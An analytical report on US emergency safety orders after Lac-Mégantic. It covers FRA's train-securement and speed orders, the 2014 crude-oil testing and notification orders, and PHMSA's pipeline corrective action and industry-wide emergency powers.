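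The accident's location in Canada also matters little, because MMA ran trains on both sides of the border, the oil came from North Dakota, and the two countries had similar rules on hand brakes. FRA could have made a stronger case by citing Canadian records. In 2009 at Nanticoke, Ontario, one crew member secured a train of 43 cars, most of them carrying dangerous goods, on a 1 percent grade. The air brakes released, the hand brakes did not hold, and nine tank cars derailed, three of which spilled about 31,000 liters of gasoline. The gasoline did not ignite. Transport Canada responded with an order to that one railway.

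MaineDOT's review provides some evidence on the other side. FRA and state inspectors made 1,201 inspection observations on Maine railroads in the first half of 2013 and found nothing that justified closing a line. The department concluded that a similar disaster would not happen in Maine if railroads followed their own practices and FRA's, but FRA doubted that they did.

On balance, the evidence supports finding an emergency for trains above the cargo threshold. A runaway was unlikely on any given night, but one could destroy a town center, exposure was growing fast, and the precautions cost little. The case for the rest of the order is weaker because FRA limited its formal finding to trains with the listed cargo on main track and sidings outside yards, yet the third, fourth and fifth requirements covered every freight train. The statute allows only what is necessary to abate the emergency,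 so a railroad that hauled only gravel could have argued that those requirements went too far. FRA could have replied that crews need one set of habits for all trains. That is sensible safety practice, but it does not clearly satisfy the statute.

### What the paperwork cost

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) estimated the order's burden at 1,981,133 hours a year, of which daily job briefings account for 1,950,000, according to its *Request for Emergency Processing of Collection of Information* (2013). FRA calculated the briefing hours by multiplying 90,000 train and engine employees by 260 working days and five minutes per briefing.

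Without the briefings, the total was 31,133 hours, or about 63 hours for each of the 491 railroads, out of 655, that FRA expected to be affected. Writing the plans took the largest part, at 40 hours per affected railroad.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Information Collection Supporting Justification* (2013) gives two answers on whether crews already held the briefings, which determines whether to count them as a new burden. In the calculation, FRA notes that existing railroad rules already largely required them. In an earlier passage, it states that it did not believe railroads had rules requiring them for all unattended trains. The new burden is tens of thousands of hours under the first answer and up to two million under the second.

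The practices that Maine's railroads reported fit the first answer better. Before FRA issued the order, all five of the state's freight railroads had told MaineDOT, at its request, how they parked trains. Most had tightened their rules since the derailment, and common practices already included locking cabs, removing reversers and telling dispatchers how many hand brakes the crew had set.

Other parts of the estimate are rough too. FRA expected 491 plans but only 50 notifications, although the order required railroads to notify FRA before using a plan. It expected no petitions for special approval, presumably because a railroad that could write its own plan had little reason to ask for an exception. The estimate also omits what may have been the largest cost, the wages of people who stayed with trains that no plan allowed a railroad to leave unattended.

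### Canada's directive

On July 23, 2013, ten days before FRA acted, Transport Canada issued an emergency directive to all railway companies. It did so under section 33 of the Railway Safety Act, which requires the minister to believe there is an immediate threat to safe railway operations. The directive acknowledged that the cause of the accident was still unknown.

| | Canada, July 23, 2013 | United States, August 2, 2013 |
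|---|---|---|
| Cargo that triggers the parking rule | One loaded tank car of dangerous goods | Five tank cars of materials poisonous to inhale, or 20 cars of listed cargo |
| Leaving such a train unattended on main track | Forbidden | Allowed under the railroad's own plan |
| Leaving it unattended on a siding | Allowed, with brakes set | Allowed under the railroad's own plan |
| Crew size | At least two for trains with loaded tank cars of dangerous goods | No requirement; the safety advisory recommended a review |
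| Hand brakes | Apply the company's existing instructions | Review the instructions, and for listed cargo report and verify the number |
| Locomotive | Protect the cab from unauthorized entry and remove the reverser | For listed cargo, lock the cab or remove and secure the reverser |
| After emergency responders leave | No requirement | Inspection by a qualified employee |
| End date | December 31, 2013 | None |

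The Canadian rule was simpler and would more certainly have prevented this accident, since MMA could not have left the train alone on the main track at Nantes. Under the American rule, MMA could have written a plan that allowed it, and the outcome would have depended on how good the plan was. The Canadian rule also covered the train with four chlorine cars and 15 oil cars. It probably cost railways more, because even one loaded tank car required an attendant. Railways could still leave trains unattended on a siding, and the one at Nantes had a derail to stop runaway cars before they reached the main track.

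The Canadian directive required less on hand brakes than the American order did. Companies had to follow their existing instructions, which at MMA meant nine brakes. A separate order issued with it required railways to write or revise their operating rules, including those on hand brakes, so the weak instructions were meant to be temporary.

The crew rule is the clearest case of regulators acting before they had the evidence. Within 17 days, Transport Canada required two-person crews, but a year later the Board could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. The Board still warned of the risks of running trains with one person, so the requirement may have been worthwhile for other reasons. In the United States, MMA had started running one-person trains in 2004 without FRA's knowledge. When FRA found out in 2006, it let the practice continue but required written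 operating instructions.

The directive was due to expire a little over five months after it was issued, so Transport Canada had to decide by then what should follow it. FRA's order set no such deadline.

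## What did the crude-oil orders of 2014 and 2015 require of shippers and railroads?

Emergency Order 28 dealt mainly with parked trains, but the oil-train accidents of the next two years involved moving ones. Between November 2013 and March 2015, oil trains derailed and burned in Alabama, North Dakota, Virginia, West Virginia and Illinois, and an ethanol train did the same in Iowa. Nobody died in these accidents, though some happened near towns. The department responded with three more industry-wide orders, listed in the table below as the testing order, the notification order and Emergency Order 30.

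| | Testing order | Notification order | Emergency Order 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 25, 2014; amended March 6 | May 7, 2014 | April 17, 2015 |
| Issued by | The Secretary, under the hazardous-materials power | The Secretary, under the hazardous-materials power | FRA, under the railroad power |
| Whom it bound | Companies that offered or carried crude oil by rail | Railroads running large trains of North Dakota crude | Railroads running large trains of flammable liquid |
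| What it acted on | Shippers' information about their oil, and the grade that decides its tank car | Emergency officials' information about oil trains | Train speed in big cities |
| Time to comply | None | 30 days | 7 days |
| Maximum civil penalty | $175,000 per violation, or per day | $175,000 per violation, or per day | $105,000 per violation |

### Packing groups and tank cars

Crude oil is a natural mixture, and oil from one well can catch fire more easily than oil from another. Federal rules sort flammable liquids into three packing groups by the temperature at which they start to boil and by their flash point, the lowest temperature at which they give off enough vapor to ignite. Group I, the most dangerous, covers liquids that start to boil at 95°F or below. Liquids that start to boil at a higher temperature belong in group II if their flash point is below 73°F and in group III if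 it is between 73°F and 140°F.

The offeror assigns the packing group. Cars for groups I and II typically have thicker shells, better shields over the tank ends and more protection for the top fittings, according to JD Supra's *US DOT Emergency Order Impacts Crude Oil* (2014), a legal briefing. Group III oil could also travel in two lighter designs, the AAR 203W and 211W, which Chemical Facility Security News (2014), a trade blog, identified as cars for low-hazard liquids.

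A shipper who graded group II oil as group III could load it into a weaker car. FRA found one shipper doing this. The company's data showed a flash point of 68°F, too low for group III, but the oil was traveling as group III in cars without the required safety features. A shipper who understates the oil's hazard may also lack the security plan required for groups I and II.

### How strong was the evidence of misclassification?

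The best evidence of misclassification came from PHMSA's sampling. From August to November 2013, during Operation Classification, inspectors tested oil from the Bakken, a shale formation in North Dakota and Montana. They took samples from trucks bound for rail terminals, from storage tanks, and from the pipes that feed rail cars. PHMSA (2014) reported in early February that shippers had put 11 of the 18 truck samples in the wrong packing group. The agency proposed fines totaling $93,000 against Hess, Whiting and Marathon.

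With only 18 samples, the true share of misgraded loads could have been anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent, even if inspectors had picked the trucks at random. PHMSA wrote in the amended order that "some" of the 11 errors put oil in too low a group, which is the dangerous direction, but did not report how many.

FRA's audits of loading terminals suggested why the errors happened. Shippers often took the oil's properties from a safety data sheet that the customer had supplied and nobody had checked. Some sheets relied on old tests. Terminals also mixed hundreds of truckloads from different sources in the same storage tank, so a test of one well's oil might not describe what went into the train.

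The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, provided the evidence the Secretary emphasized most. On January 23, 2014, it told PHMSA that Canadian authorities had tested oil from nine undamaged cars of the Lac-Mégantic train. The oil belonged in group II but was documented as group III. The NTSB also recommended that PHMSA require shippers to test hazardous materials and document the results.

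The other accidents that the Secretary cited showed how badly oil trains can burn, but they provide little evidence about grading. At Aliceville, Alabama, in November 2013, a 90-car train derailed in a rural area and 11 cars caught fire, with no reported injuries. At Casselton, North Dakota, the following month, 18 tank cars ruptured after an oil train hit a derailed grain car, and about 1,400 people evacuated. The order put the Casselton spill at 400,000 gallons and the damage at $8 million, figures the NTSB later raised to about 476,000 gallons and $13.5 million. The Secretary did not claim that either train carried misgraded oil.

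The evidence showed that shippers often graded Bakken oil carelessly, but it was weaker on how much harm this caused, because the grade affected the choice of tank car only for oil shipped in one of the lighter designs. O'Brien (2014), in *Crude Beginnings to Regulating the Rail Transportation of Oil*, cites an estimate, without giving its source, that the tougher grading would affect less than 3 percent of US tank cars. The standard DOT-111 tank car remained legal for oil in all three groups, although the NTSB had already described it as having "a high incidence of failure" in accidents.

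### What the first version of the testing order required

The February 25 order mainly required shippers to test their oil and to treat all crude oil shipped by rail as group I or II, even if the tests placed it in group III.

The ban on group III was clear and directly addressed the tank-car problem. Even if a shipper wrongly graded oil as group III, the oil would still have to travel in a car approved for group I or II.

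The testing requirement caused most of the trouble. Tests had to be able to determine flash point, boiling point, corrosivity to steel and aluminum, the content of compounds such as hydrogen sulfide, the percentage of flammable gases, and vapor pressure at 50°C. Only flash point and boiling point determine the packing group. The order also required shippers to test a sample of each "bulk quantity" before offering it for transport, and to keep records of the testing.

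Lawyers disagreed about how often the order required shippers to test. According to an analysis on Mondaq (2014), a legal news site, shippers had to sample every trainload at a minimum. A JD Supra briefing described the requirement as unclear. National Law Review's *US Department of Transportation Issues Emergency Order Requiring Additional Testing* (2014) noted that the department required testing of "sufficient frequency and quality" without explaining what would be sufficient. Companies that misjudged the requirement risked penalties of $175,000 a day.

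The order's scope was also confusing. The U.S. Department of Transportation's press release, *DOT Issues Emergency Order Requiring Stricter Standards to Transport Crude Oil* (2014), described it as an order to test oil from the Bakken. The order itself covered crude oil from anywhere, and its testing clause did not mention rail.

Some shippers may not have known about the order. Chemical Facility Security News, whose author had learned of the order from a trade magazine, reported that the department had not yet published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, or put it on the FRA or PHMSA websites.

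The American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), the refiners' trade association, objected on the day the order came out. Its president, Charles Drevna, asked how often shippers had to test and whether enough tank cars would be available, as Oil & Gas Journal's *DOT emergency order covers Bakken crude transportation by rail* reported. He also wanted the department to publish the data from Operation Classification so companies could check the evidence behind the order.

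The vague wording was a bigger problem because companies did most of their testing at or near the well, and they usually had flash and boiling points by the time the oil reached the railroad. If they had to test again at the terminal, they would need somewhere to store the oil while they waited for a laboratory. The oil industry also lacked agreed methods for some of the work. *US federal emergency order requires tests of crude oil before shipment* (The Canadian Press, 2014) reported that Jack Gerard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, had estimated the week before that industry testing standards could take several months to finish.

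### The amendment of March 6

On February 27, AFPM wrote to ask the Secretary to change the order. According to *Crude by rail emergency order* (McAleavey, 2014), AFPM complained that the testing went far beyond existing regulations and that the industry had received no advance notice. The Secretary replaced the order a week later, nine days after issuing it.

| | February 25 version | March 6 version |
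|---|---|---|
| Properties to test | Six, including vapor pressure and flammable gases | Flash point and boiling point; existing rules still applied to other hazards |
| When to test | Before offering each bulk quantity, on the stricter reading | Within the "reasonable, recent past" |
| Older test results | Outdated data sheets not enough | Acceptable if the shipper knew they still represented the oil |
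| Transport covered | Unclear for testing | Rail tank cars only |
| Group III oil | Ship as group I or II | Ship as group I or II, but documents could still describe it as group III |
| Relabeling oil to avoid the order | Not addressed | Forbidden |

The new version still let each shipper decide how often to test. Shippers had to consider how much their oil varied with the time, temperature and place of extraction, and take samples that represented any blend. BIC Magazine's *DOT clarifies emergency crude by rail order* noted that the department did not define "reasonable" or "recent", but that AFPM was satisfied because its members no longer faced a test before every shipment. National Law Review's *US Department of Transportation Issues Superseding Amended Emergency Order* (2014) described the new version as a more reasonable balance.

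The narrower list of tests was easier to defend because flash and boiling points determine the packing group, and federal rules already listed approved methods for measuring them. But the department gave up information it wanted. In January it had warned that unprocessed crude might contain dissolved gas, and when it amended the order it acknowledged that the volatility of Bakken oil was still partly unknown. PHMSA continued its own sampling and later told Congress that its 2014 data suggested Bakken oil might be more volatile than most US crude.

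Testing still mattered after the ban on group III, partly because the amended order let shippers keep describing oil as group III on their documents. If that description was wrong, firefighters would get wrong information even though the oil was in a permitted car.

Canada had already found a simpler way to get oil tested. Under Transport Canada's Protective Direction No. 31, anyone who had not tested their crude since July 7, 2013 had to do so immediately and ship it as group I, the strictest grade, until they finished. Shippers who delayed had to keep using that grade, and the government did not need to judge whether each company was testing often enough. The direction did not specify how often to test afterward.

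The department could probably have avoided the worst problems by showing a draft to a few shippers. The Secretary had met rail and oil executives on January 16, almost six weeks before the order. He corrected the order after nine days, without a formal hearing, and companies had until March 17 to petition for a review of the original. Until the correction, however, shippers faced heavy penalties under a rule that their own lawyers could not interpret.

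### The notification order of May 2014

On April 30, 2014, a 105-car oil train derailed in Lynchburg, Virginia. Seventeen cars left the track, one broke open and caught fire, and about 350 people evacuated. Three cars ended up in the James River, and up to 30,000 gallons of oil spilled into it.

A week later the Secretary ordered railroads to tell states about large oil trains. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Emergency Restriction/Prohibition Order* (2014) applied to any railroad that carried at least 1,000,000 gallons of Bakken crude in a single train. Each railroad had 30 days to write to the emergency response commission of every state where it ran these trains. These commissions, established by a 1986 law, coordinate local planning for chemical accidents.

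The notice had to include:

- the expected number of trains per week through each county
- the routes
- a description of the oil and instructions for responding to a spill or fire
- a contact person at the railroad

A railroad had to update the notice before the weekly number of trains changed by 25 percent or more. If it had reported 20 trains a week through a county, it had to send an update before running 25 or cutting back to 15. FRA could ask for copies of the notices and planned to audit them.

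The department chose the 1,000,000-gallon threshold partly because it already appeared in the rules on spill plans for oil facilities on land. A rail tank car holds about 30,000 gallons, so the threshold is about 35 cars. The oil trains in the accidents that the department cited all had more than 70. A train with 30 cars of Bakken crude was exempt, although Emergency Order 28 required special care for parked trains with 20 cars of flammable liquid. Ethanol was exempt at any volume, as was crude oil from other regions.

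The hazardous-materials law does not mention a duty to send letters, so the department added a prohibition. A railroad that had not notified a state within 30 days could not run the trains there until it did. The threat of losing that traffic was probably a stronger incentive than the fine.

Notification cannot prevent a derailment, so the order could reduce only part of the hazard. The department argued that local firefighters usually arrive before any railroad employee or federal official, and that they might not know such trains passed through their area until one crashed. A county that expected 20 oil trains a week could train for an oil fire and stock foam, but the notices gave only weekly estimates, so it would not know when the next train was due or exactly what was in it.

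The order required railroads to help the state commissions pass the information in the notices to local responders, but the department did not specify whether the commissions had to keep it from the public.

A security argument for keeping the notices secret would be fairly weak, because they contained routes and weekly totals but no timetables, and anyone near the track can see a train of 100 tank cars. Residents also had good reason to want the information because they might have to evacuate. Railroads could make a somewhat stronger argument that the notices would reveal their traffic to competitors. If states had seen a draft of the order, they would probably have asked whether the notices could be made public, and one sentence in the order could have settled much of that question.

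On the same day, FRA and PHMSA issued a safety advisory urging shippers to use their strongest tank cars for Bakken oil and to avoid older DOT-111 cars where possible. In *U.S. DOT Takes New Emergency Actions as Part of Comprehensive Strategy* (2014), the Secretary of Transportation said that "all options are on the table".

### Emergency Order 30 and train speed

After three more derailments in early 2015, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued its *Emergency Order Establishing a Maximum Operating Speed of 40 mph* (2015). The order applied in "high-threat urban areas", which are large metropolitan areas listed in federal transport security rules. Each area includes a 10-mile buffer zone.

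The order covered trains with at least 20 loaded tank cars of flammable liquid in a continuous block, or at least 35 anywhere in the train, if at least one of those cars was a DOT-111. That category included the newer CPC-1232 cars, which the industry had been building to a stronger standard since 2011. In practice, the order applied to crude oil and ethanol trains.

The industry's usual limit for trains with 20 or more loads of hazardous material was 50 mph. In 2014, the major railroads agreed to run crude-oil trains at no more than 40 mph in the same urban areas if the train included an older DOT-111 car. Emergency Order 30 made the 40 mph limit binding and extended it to ethanol, to trains made up entirely of newer cars, and to railroads that had not signed the agreement. The order changed little for some companies, such as BNSF, the second-largest freight railroad, which had already lowered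 its limit to 35 mph in large municipal areas.

FRA's main argument was that the energy of a moving train increases with the square of its speed, so a train has 36 percent less energy at 40 mph than at 50 mph. With less energy, fewer cars are likely to derail, and those that do hit each other less hard. A study for FRA by the engineering firm Sharma & Associates modeled derailments at 30, 40 and 50 mph and found that punctures became more likely as speed rose.

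### Were the trains that derailed going faster than 40 mph?

None of the three trains that derailed in early 2015 was going as fast as 40 mph.

| | Dubuque, Iowa, February 4 | Mount Carbon, West Virginia, February 16 | Galena, Illinois, March 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | Ethanol | Bakken crude | Bakken crude |
| Speed | 24 mph | 33 mph | 23 mph |
| Energy compared with the same train at 40 mph | 36% | 68% | 33% |
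| Cars punctured | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Cars torn open by heat | Not reported | 13 | 7 |
| Reported spill | About 53,000 gallons | Almost 379,000 gallons | Not reported |

Each train was of the type the order covered, but none of the three derailment sites is in a listed urban area, so the order would not have applied there. The trains would have complied with it if it had.

The train at Mount Carbon was also well under its 50 mph limit. Three days after the accident, FRA's acting head, Sarah Feinberg, told reporters that speed did not appear to have been a factor, according to Insurance Journal (2015). FRA had not established the causes of the three accidents when it issued the order in April. In October, FRA's *Accident Findings Report* (2015) concluded that the Mount Carbon train had broken a rail with an internal defect. The *FRA Factual Railroad Accident Report* lists a maximum of 40 mph for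 freight trains on the track at Galena, so the order would have changed nothing there even if Galena had been on the list.

The damage at Galena is the strongest evidence against relying on a 40 mph limit. The train had a third of the kinetic energy it would have had at the order's limit. No car was punctured, but oil escaped through valves and fittings, and heat tore seven cars open. A lower speed makes punctures less likely, but it cannot keep a tank from bursting in a fire. All the derailed cars at Galena and Mount Carbon were the newer CPC-1232 type, without the outer steel jackets that some CPC-1232s have.

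FRA acknowledged that trains had released oil at lower speeds, but argued that a derailment at 50 mph in a big city would probably be worse than one at 40. That is true but does not show that 40 was slow enough. The agency considered lower limits but rejected them because its analysis suggested that slower trains would cause delays, so more trains would stop on main tracks and move in and out of sidings, which has its own risks. Shippers might also add oil trains to make up for the delays. FRA considered the effects on commerce and passenger trains too, although the railroad law does not require this.

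These concerns are reasonable, but FRA did not publish the figures in the order, so readers cannot tell how the agency compared 40 mph with 35 or 30. BNSF had chosen 35 mph for its own trains, which suggests a somewhat lower limit was workable on at least one large network.

The choice of area is also open to criticism, because a security list identifies places that might attract terrorists, and these only partly overlap with the places where a derailment could kill many people. Lac-Mégantic, for example, was a small town. Chemical Facility Security News (2015) pointed out that a similar Canadian speed directive, issued the same month, covered much smaller cities.

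On May 6, 2015, less than three weeks after FRA issued the order, another oil train derailed near Heimdal, North Dakota, after a wheel broke. NTSB's *BNSF Railway Crude Oil Unit Train Derailment* gives the train's speed as 45 mph, while the Federal Railroad Administration's *FRA Factual Railroad Accident Report* gives a recorded speed of 24 mph. The order did not apply in that rural area at either speed.

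FRA set Emergency Order 30 to end when a PHMSA rule on tank cars and train speeds took effect. PHMSA had already written the rule, which had been under White House review since February. PHMSA published it as *Enhanced Tank Car Standards and Operational Controls* (2015) on May 8, three weeks after the emergency order.

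## What can PHMSA order pipeline operators to do, and has it used the power on the whole industry?

PHMSA can issue two kinds of emergency order to pipeline operators. A corrective action order binds one company, and PHMSA has long used these orders after ruptures and serious leaks. PHMSA has also had the power to issue industry-wide orders since 2016, but it does not appear to have used it.

### A corrective action order from start to finish

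To issue a corrective action order, PHMSA must find that a pipeline "is or would be hazardous to life, property, or the environment". This test is easier to meet than the imminent hazard test, because officials don't have to consider whether harm might occur before a proceeding ends. If they act before a hearing, though, they must still find that delay would be dangerous.

On May 19, 2015, Plains Pipeline's Line 901, which carried heavy crude oil, ruptured close to Refugio State Beach in Santa Barbara County, California. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Plains Pipeline, L.P. Information Sheet*, about 2,934 barrels (123,000 gallons) escaped. The oil ran through three culverts to the Pacific, 722 feet away, and drifted as far south as Orange County. PHMSA later found that a control room operator had inhibited an alarm that could have helped staff recognize the rupture. The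 company's spill plan also did not adequately account for a culvert built after the pipeline.

PHMSA's *Enforcement Action Details*, its public page on the case, gives the dates of the main steps.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 19, 2015 | Line 901 ruptures |
| May 21, 2015 | PHMSA issues the corrective action order |
| June 3, 2015 | First amendment |
| November 12, 2015 | Second amendment |
| June 16, 2016 | Third amendment |
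| March 13, 2020 | Date on the court complaint and the proposed consent decree |
| October 29, 2020 | PHMSA closes the case |

PHMSA's first order, two days after the spill, required Plains to shut down Line 901. The order did not depend on knowing exactly why the pipe had failed, which nobody could have known yet. As the investigation progressed, PHMSA amended the order to add measures to check and protect the pipe, and extended the requirements to a second pipeline, Line 903.

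Before restarting either line, Plains had to produce a plan that dealt with corrosion under insulation, which can trap water against the steel and hide the resulting damage. The California Attorney General's Office describes this requirement in a court petition, which calls the lines by their newer names, CA-324 and CA-325.

The order ended when a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, took over the requirements Plains had not yet met. The decree gave Plains several ways to satisfy the corrosion requirement, including obtaining a special permit, in which PHMSA allows an operator to depart from a regulation under set conditions. The conditions here included more frequent inspections and stricter standards for deciding when to repair corroded pipe.

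The case closed almost five and a half years after the first order. Officials wrote that order in two days, but PHMSA amended it three times, so Plains was not bound by the original version throughout. The word "emergency" fits most of that period only loosely, because the immediate danger ended once the oil stopped flowing, and the order then served mainly to control the conditions for a restart.

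### How far an order to one company can reach

In a more recent case, Energy Transfer's Twin Oaks pipeline leaked jet fuel in Upper Makefield Township, Pennsylvania, for at least 16 months and contaminated household wells, Insurance Journal reported. Residents complained of odors in September 2023, but the leak was too small for the company to find at the time. The company estimates that just over 6,000 gallons spilled, or roughly 12 gallons a day.

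The fuel came from under a repair sleeve, a steel shell fitted around a damaged stretch of pipe. A Type A sleeve strengthens the pipe but cannot contain a leak, because its ends are not welded to the pipe. A Type B sleeve has welded ends and is supposed to contain leaks. The sleeve at Upper Makefield was a Type A from the mid-1990s, and PHMSA counted 44 similar ones on the line in its preliminary report.

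In May 2025 PHMSA ordered Energy Transfer's subsidiary Sunoco to inspect every Type A sleeve on the 105-mile pipeline. The order came at least three months after the company found the leak, compared with two days at Refugio. Under the order, the line also runs at 20 percent lower pressure, a common precaution because it gives the pipe a known margin. A weak spot that has held at 1,000 pounds per square inch, for example, has already withstood 1.25 times the load it bears at 800. Lower pressure only slows an existing leak, though, and some residents and local officials wanted the line shut.

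Then an Energy Transfer crude oil line in Macomb County, Michigan, leaked about 600 gallons from a failed Type B sleeve. In September 2026 PHMSA issued a corrective action order covering all the hazardous liquid pipelines of Energy Transfer and its subsidiaries. WHYY's *Sunoco pipeline leak similar to Upper Makefield spill prompts federal directive* (2026) reports that the company must restrict pressure and inventory its sleeves, among other measures. PHMSA found a "system-wide risk" of similar failures, based on the resemblance between the two leaks, the company's apparent inability to detect them, and its inability to find repair records for either failed sleeve or for hundreds of others.

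Two small leaks therefore led to an order covering a very large network, most of which had shown no fault. The missing records make the order's breadth easier to defend, because without them neither PHMSA nor the company can tell which sleeves crews installed properly. But the order cannot cover other companies. PHMSA said in 2016 that the statute did not let it address a corrective action order to more than one owner or operator. Another operator with the same sleeves and the same gaps in its records would need its own order, with findings about its own pipelines.

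### The gap that Congress filled in 2016

Before 2016, PHMSA had no quick way to bind several operators at once. It could issue separate orders to each operator, start a rulemaking or publish an advisory bulletin, which is the pipeline version of a safety advisory.

On September 9, 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric gas transmission line ruptured in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The company's records described the pipe as seamless, but investigators found that it had a seam with defective welds. The error was dangerous because operators rely partly on such records to work out the highest safe pressure for a line. Other companies also had old pipe and questionable records.

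In January 2011 PHMSA published a bulletin urging operators to check whether the records behind their pressure limits were traceable, verifiable and complete. PHMSA could still penalize companies that broke its existing pressure rules, but a company did not violate any order by ignoring the bulletin, or by finding gaps and keeping the same pressure while it looked for the missing records. PHMSA published a binding rule on October 1, 2019, almost nine years later. The rule required gas operators to reconfirm the pressure limits of many lines that lacked adequate records, and gave them until 2035 to finish.

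If the 2016 power had existed then, PHMSA could have ordered operators to lower the pressure until they had found the records or tested the pipe. But it might have had trouble justifying a nationwide order. PHMSA would have had to show a substantial likelihood of serious harm, and a missing record is a reason to worry about a pipe but doesn't show that the pipe is weak. An order limited to old, untested lines in populated areas would have been much easier to justify than one that covered every line with missing records.

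Congress closed this gap in June 2016. PHMSA issued temporary regulations on October 14, about eight weeks after the 60-day deadline, and published the final ones on the same day as the gas rule.

### How PHMSA would issue an industry-wide order

PHMSA's Administrator, who heads the agency, makes the decision. The Associate Administrator for Pipeline Safety, one level down, issues corrective action orders.

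As an invented example of how the procedure would run, suppose that after the Upper Makefield leak PHMSA had wanted to bind every operator that used Type A sleeves.

1. The Administrator decides that the sleeves, or the way companies installed them, are causing an imminent hazard.
2. She considers what the order would do to safety, fuel supply and the economy, and consults others as she sees fit. The Department of Energy would be an obvious choice, since pressure cuts on many fuel lines at once could cause shortages.
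3. She writes the order. It describes the hazard, identifies the operators it binds and tells them what to do, for instance to list their sleeves within 30 days and reduce pressure wherever they have no installation records.
4. The order also explains how she fitted these measures to the hazard, why orders to single operators would not be enough, and how a company can seek relief.
5. PHMSA delivers the order to each operator it expects to affect, and publishes it.
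6. An operator that has checked and repaired its sleeves can ask PHMSA to release it while the order continues for the rest.

The fourth step would probably be the hardest, because PHMSA would have to explain why it could not send a corrective action order to each company with a known problem. Its best answer would be that it did not yet know which companies had the problem.

PHMSA's temporary 2016 regulations differed from this procedure in several ways. The trade associations asked for more protection, and PHMSA agreed to much of it.

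| Issue | Temporary regulations, 2016 | What commenters wanted | Final regulations, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | A violation of pipeline law that caused an imminent hazard could justify an order | No order based on a violation that the company had not had a chance to dispute | The finding must concern an unsafe condition or practice; PHMSA can describe possible violations as preliminary facts |
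| Extent | No limit in the text of the regulation | The statute's limit, only what is necessary to abate the hazard | Limit added |
| Delivery | Publication in the Federal Register and on PHMSA's website | The usual delivery to each company | Delivery to each company with proof of receipt, as well as publication |
| Early release | Not addressed | A way out for operators that fix the hazard first | PHMSA confirmed that it can release operators individually |
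| Consultation | The Administrator decides when it is appropriate | Consultation every time, on the gas pipeline association's reading of the law | Unchanged |

The change on delivery was worth making because the government was slow to publish the department's first crude-oil order in 2014, so some shippers may not have known about it. Individual delivery is easier for pipelines than it would have been for oil shippers, because PHMSA knows who the pipeline operators are from their annual reports.

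The change on violations mattered less in practice. The American Gas Association and other groups feared that an order would label a company a lawbreaker before it could respond. PHMSA replied that it would not use emergency orders to allege or find violations, but that it could still open a separate penalty case. It kept the right to rely on the same facts in both, which seems reasonable, because if an accident shows that many operators skip a required test, an order about the danger would be hard to write without mentioning the requirement.

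The Interstate Natural Gas Association of America argued that Congress let PHMSA choose whom to consult but not skip consultation altogether. It wanted PHMSA at least to ask the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate gas pipelines, how any order would affect energy supplies. The statute's wording, that PHMSA "shall" consult "as the Secretary determines appropriate", can support either reading. PHMSA's reading, which lets the Administrator skip consultation, is more practical in a real emergency, but consultation might have caught the mistakes in the 2014 testing order.

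PHMSA also added a review of any order still in force after 365 days, a protection no commenter had requested. If the hazard remains, the order could last as long as the required rulemaking takes. Corrective action orders have no such review, and the Refugio order ran for more than five years.

Chaparral Energy, an oil company, asked PHMSA to extend the new trial-type hearing for emergency orders to corrective action orders, because PHMSA can issue those before a hearing too. PHMSA declined, saying the request was outside the scope of the rulemaking and Congress had presumably provided the fuller hearing because an emergency order could affect far more companies. Chaparral still had a fair point, because a company whose main line PHMSA has shut down loses just as much whether or not PHMSA has shut down its competitors too.

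### Has PHMSA ever used it?

PHMSA had not used the power by October 2019, according to the law firm Bracewell's briefing *PHMSA Updates its Latest Enforcement Tool* (2019). The firm thought the final regulations made an order more likely. A news search found no order to pipeline operators between then and October 2026. PHMSA's own enforcement records would be stronger evidence, but an industry-wide order would be hard to miss because PHMSA has to publish it and send it to every operator it expects the order to affect.

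One innocent explanation is that no hazard has been serious enough to justify an industry-wide order. If such a hazard arises about once every ten years, the chance of seeing none in the first ten years is about 37 percent. If one arises every two years, the chance is less than 1 percent. So this explanation is plausible only if such hazards are rare.

At least two problems since 2016 resemble the examples PHMSA gave of when it might use the power. The first involves Type A sleeves, about which PHMSA published a notice for all operators of hazardous liquid pipelines. According to PolicyRisk's *PHMSA Warns of Risks in Pipeline Repair Sleeves* (2026), PHMSA cited failures at Belton, South Carolina, in December 2014, at Huntersville, North Carolina, in August 2020, and at Upper Makefield in January 2025. The three lines belonged to different companies: Plantation Pipe Line, Colonial Pipeline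 and Energy Transfer. PolicyRisk dates the notice to January 28, 2026, while WHYY dates it to June.

Three failures in just over ten years imply a chance of between a third and a half of another during a two-year rulemaking. This is a crude estimate from very few events, and it covers failures of any size. Still, it suggests that PHMSA could have made a case for an imminent hazard if it considered the danger over the time a rule would take.

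There were also good reasons not to order every operator to inspect its Type A sleeves. Operators would have had to dig up many sound repairs, and digging around a live pipeline is risky. The order also would not have caught the Michigan leak, which came from a Type B sleeve. A wider corrective action order in May 2025, covering all of Energy Transfer's lines and both types of sleeve, might have caught it. On this evidence, the narrow scope of the order to one company is a more obvious weakness than the lack of an industry-wide order.

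The second problem is more troubling because people died. In March 2023 a gas explosion at a candy factory in West Reading, Pennsylvania, killed seven people and injured ten. The NTSB traced it to a 1982 Aldyl A plastic fitting that had degraded in ground heated by a corroded steam pipe. PHMSA responded with an advisory bulletin on January 22, 2026, almost three years later, according to National Law Review's *PHMSA Issues Advisory Bulletin to Owners and Operators of Natural Gas Distribution* (2026).

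A vulnerable part in many companies' systems is close to PHMSA's own example of a manufacturing flaw. But the NTSB had asked for a bulletin, and its investigation took time. The danger also depended partly on local conditions, including a steam pipe that the gas company hadn't known was there. PHMSA could point to binding rules that already require gas distributors to identify and manage threats to their pipes, and the bulletin mostly reminded them of that duty. Whether the reminder was enough depends on how many distributors had overlooked the fittings, which an emergency order could have made them report.

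PHMSA might also have found the power too demanding to use. It has to justify an industry-wide order in more detail than FRA does under the railroad law, and then defend the order at a hearing if a company asks for one. A bulletin requires neither step, and an order to one company is usually based on a leak that has already happened. PHMSA has not published anything saying that these burdens deterred it, so this is a guess.

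The power may also have had some effect without being used, because an operator has more reason to act on a bulletin if it knows PHMSA can follow it with an order. Testing this would require comparing how operators responded to bulletins before and after 2016, but PHMSA doesn't routinely collect their responses.

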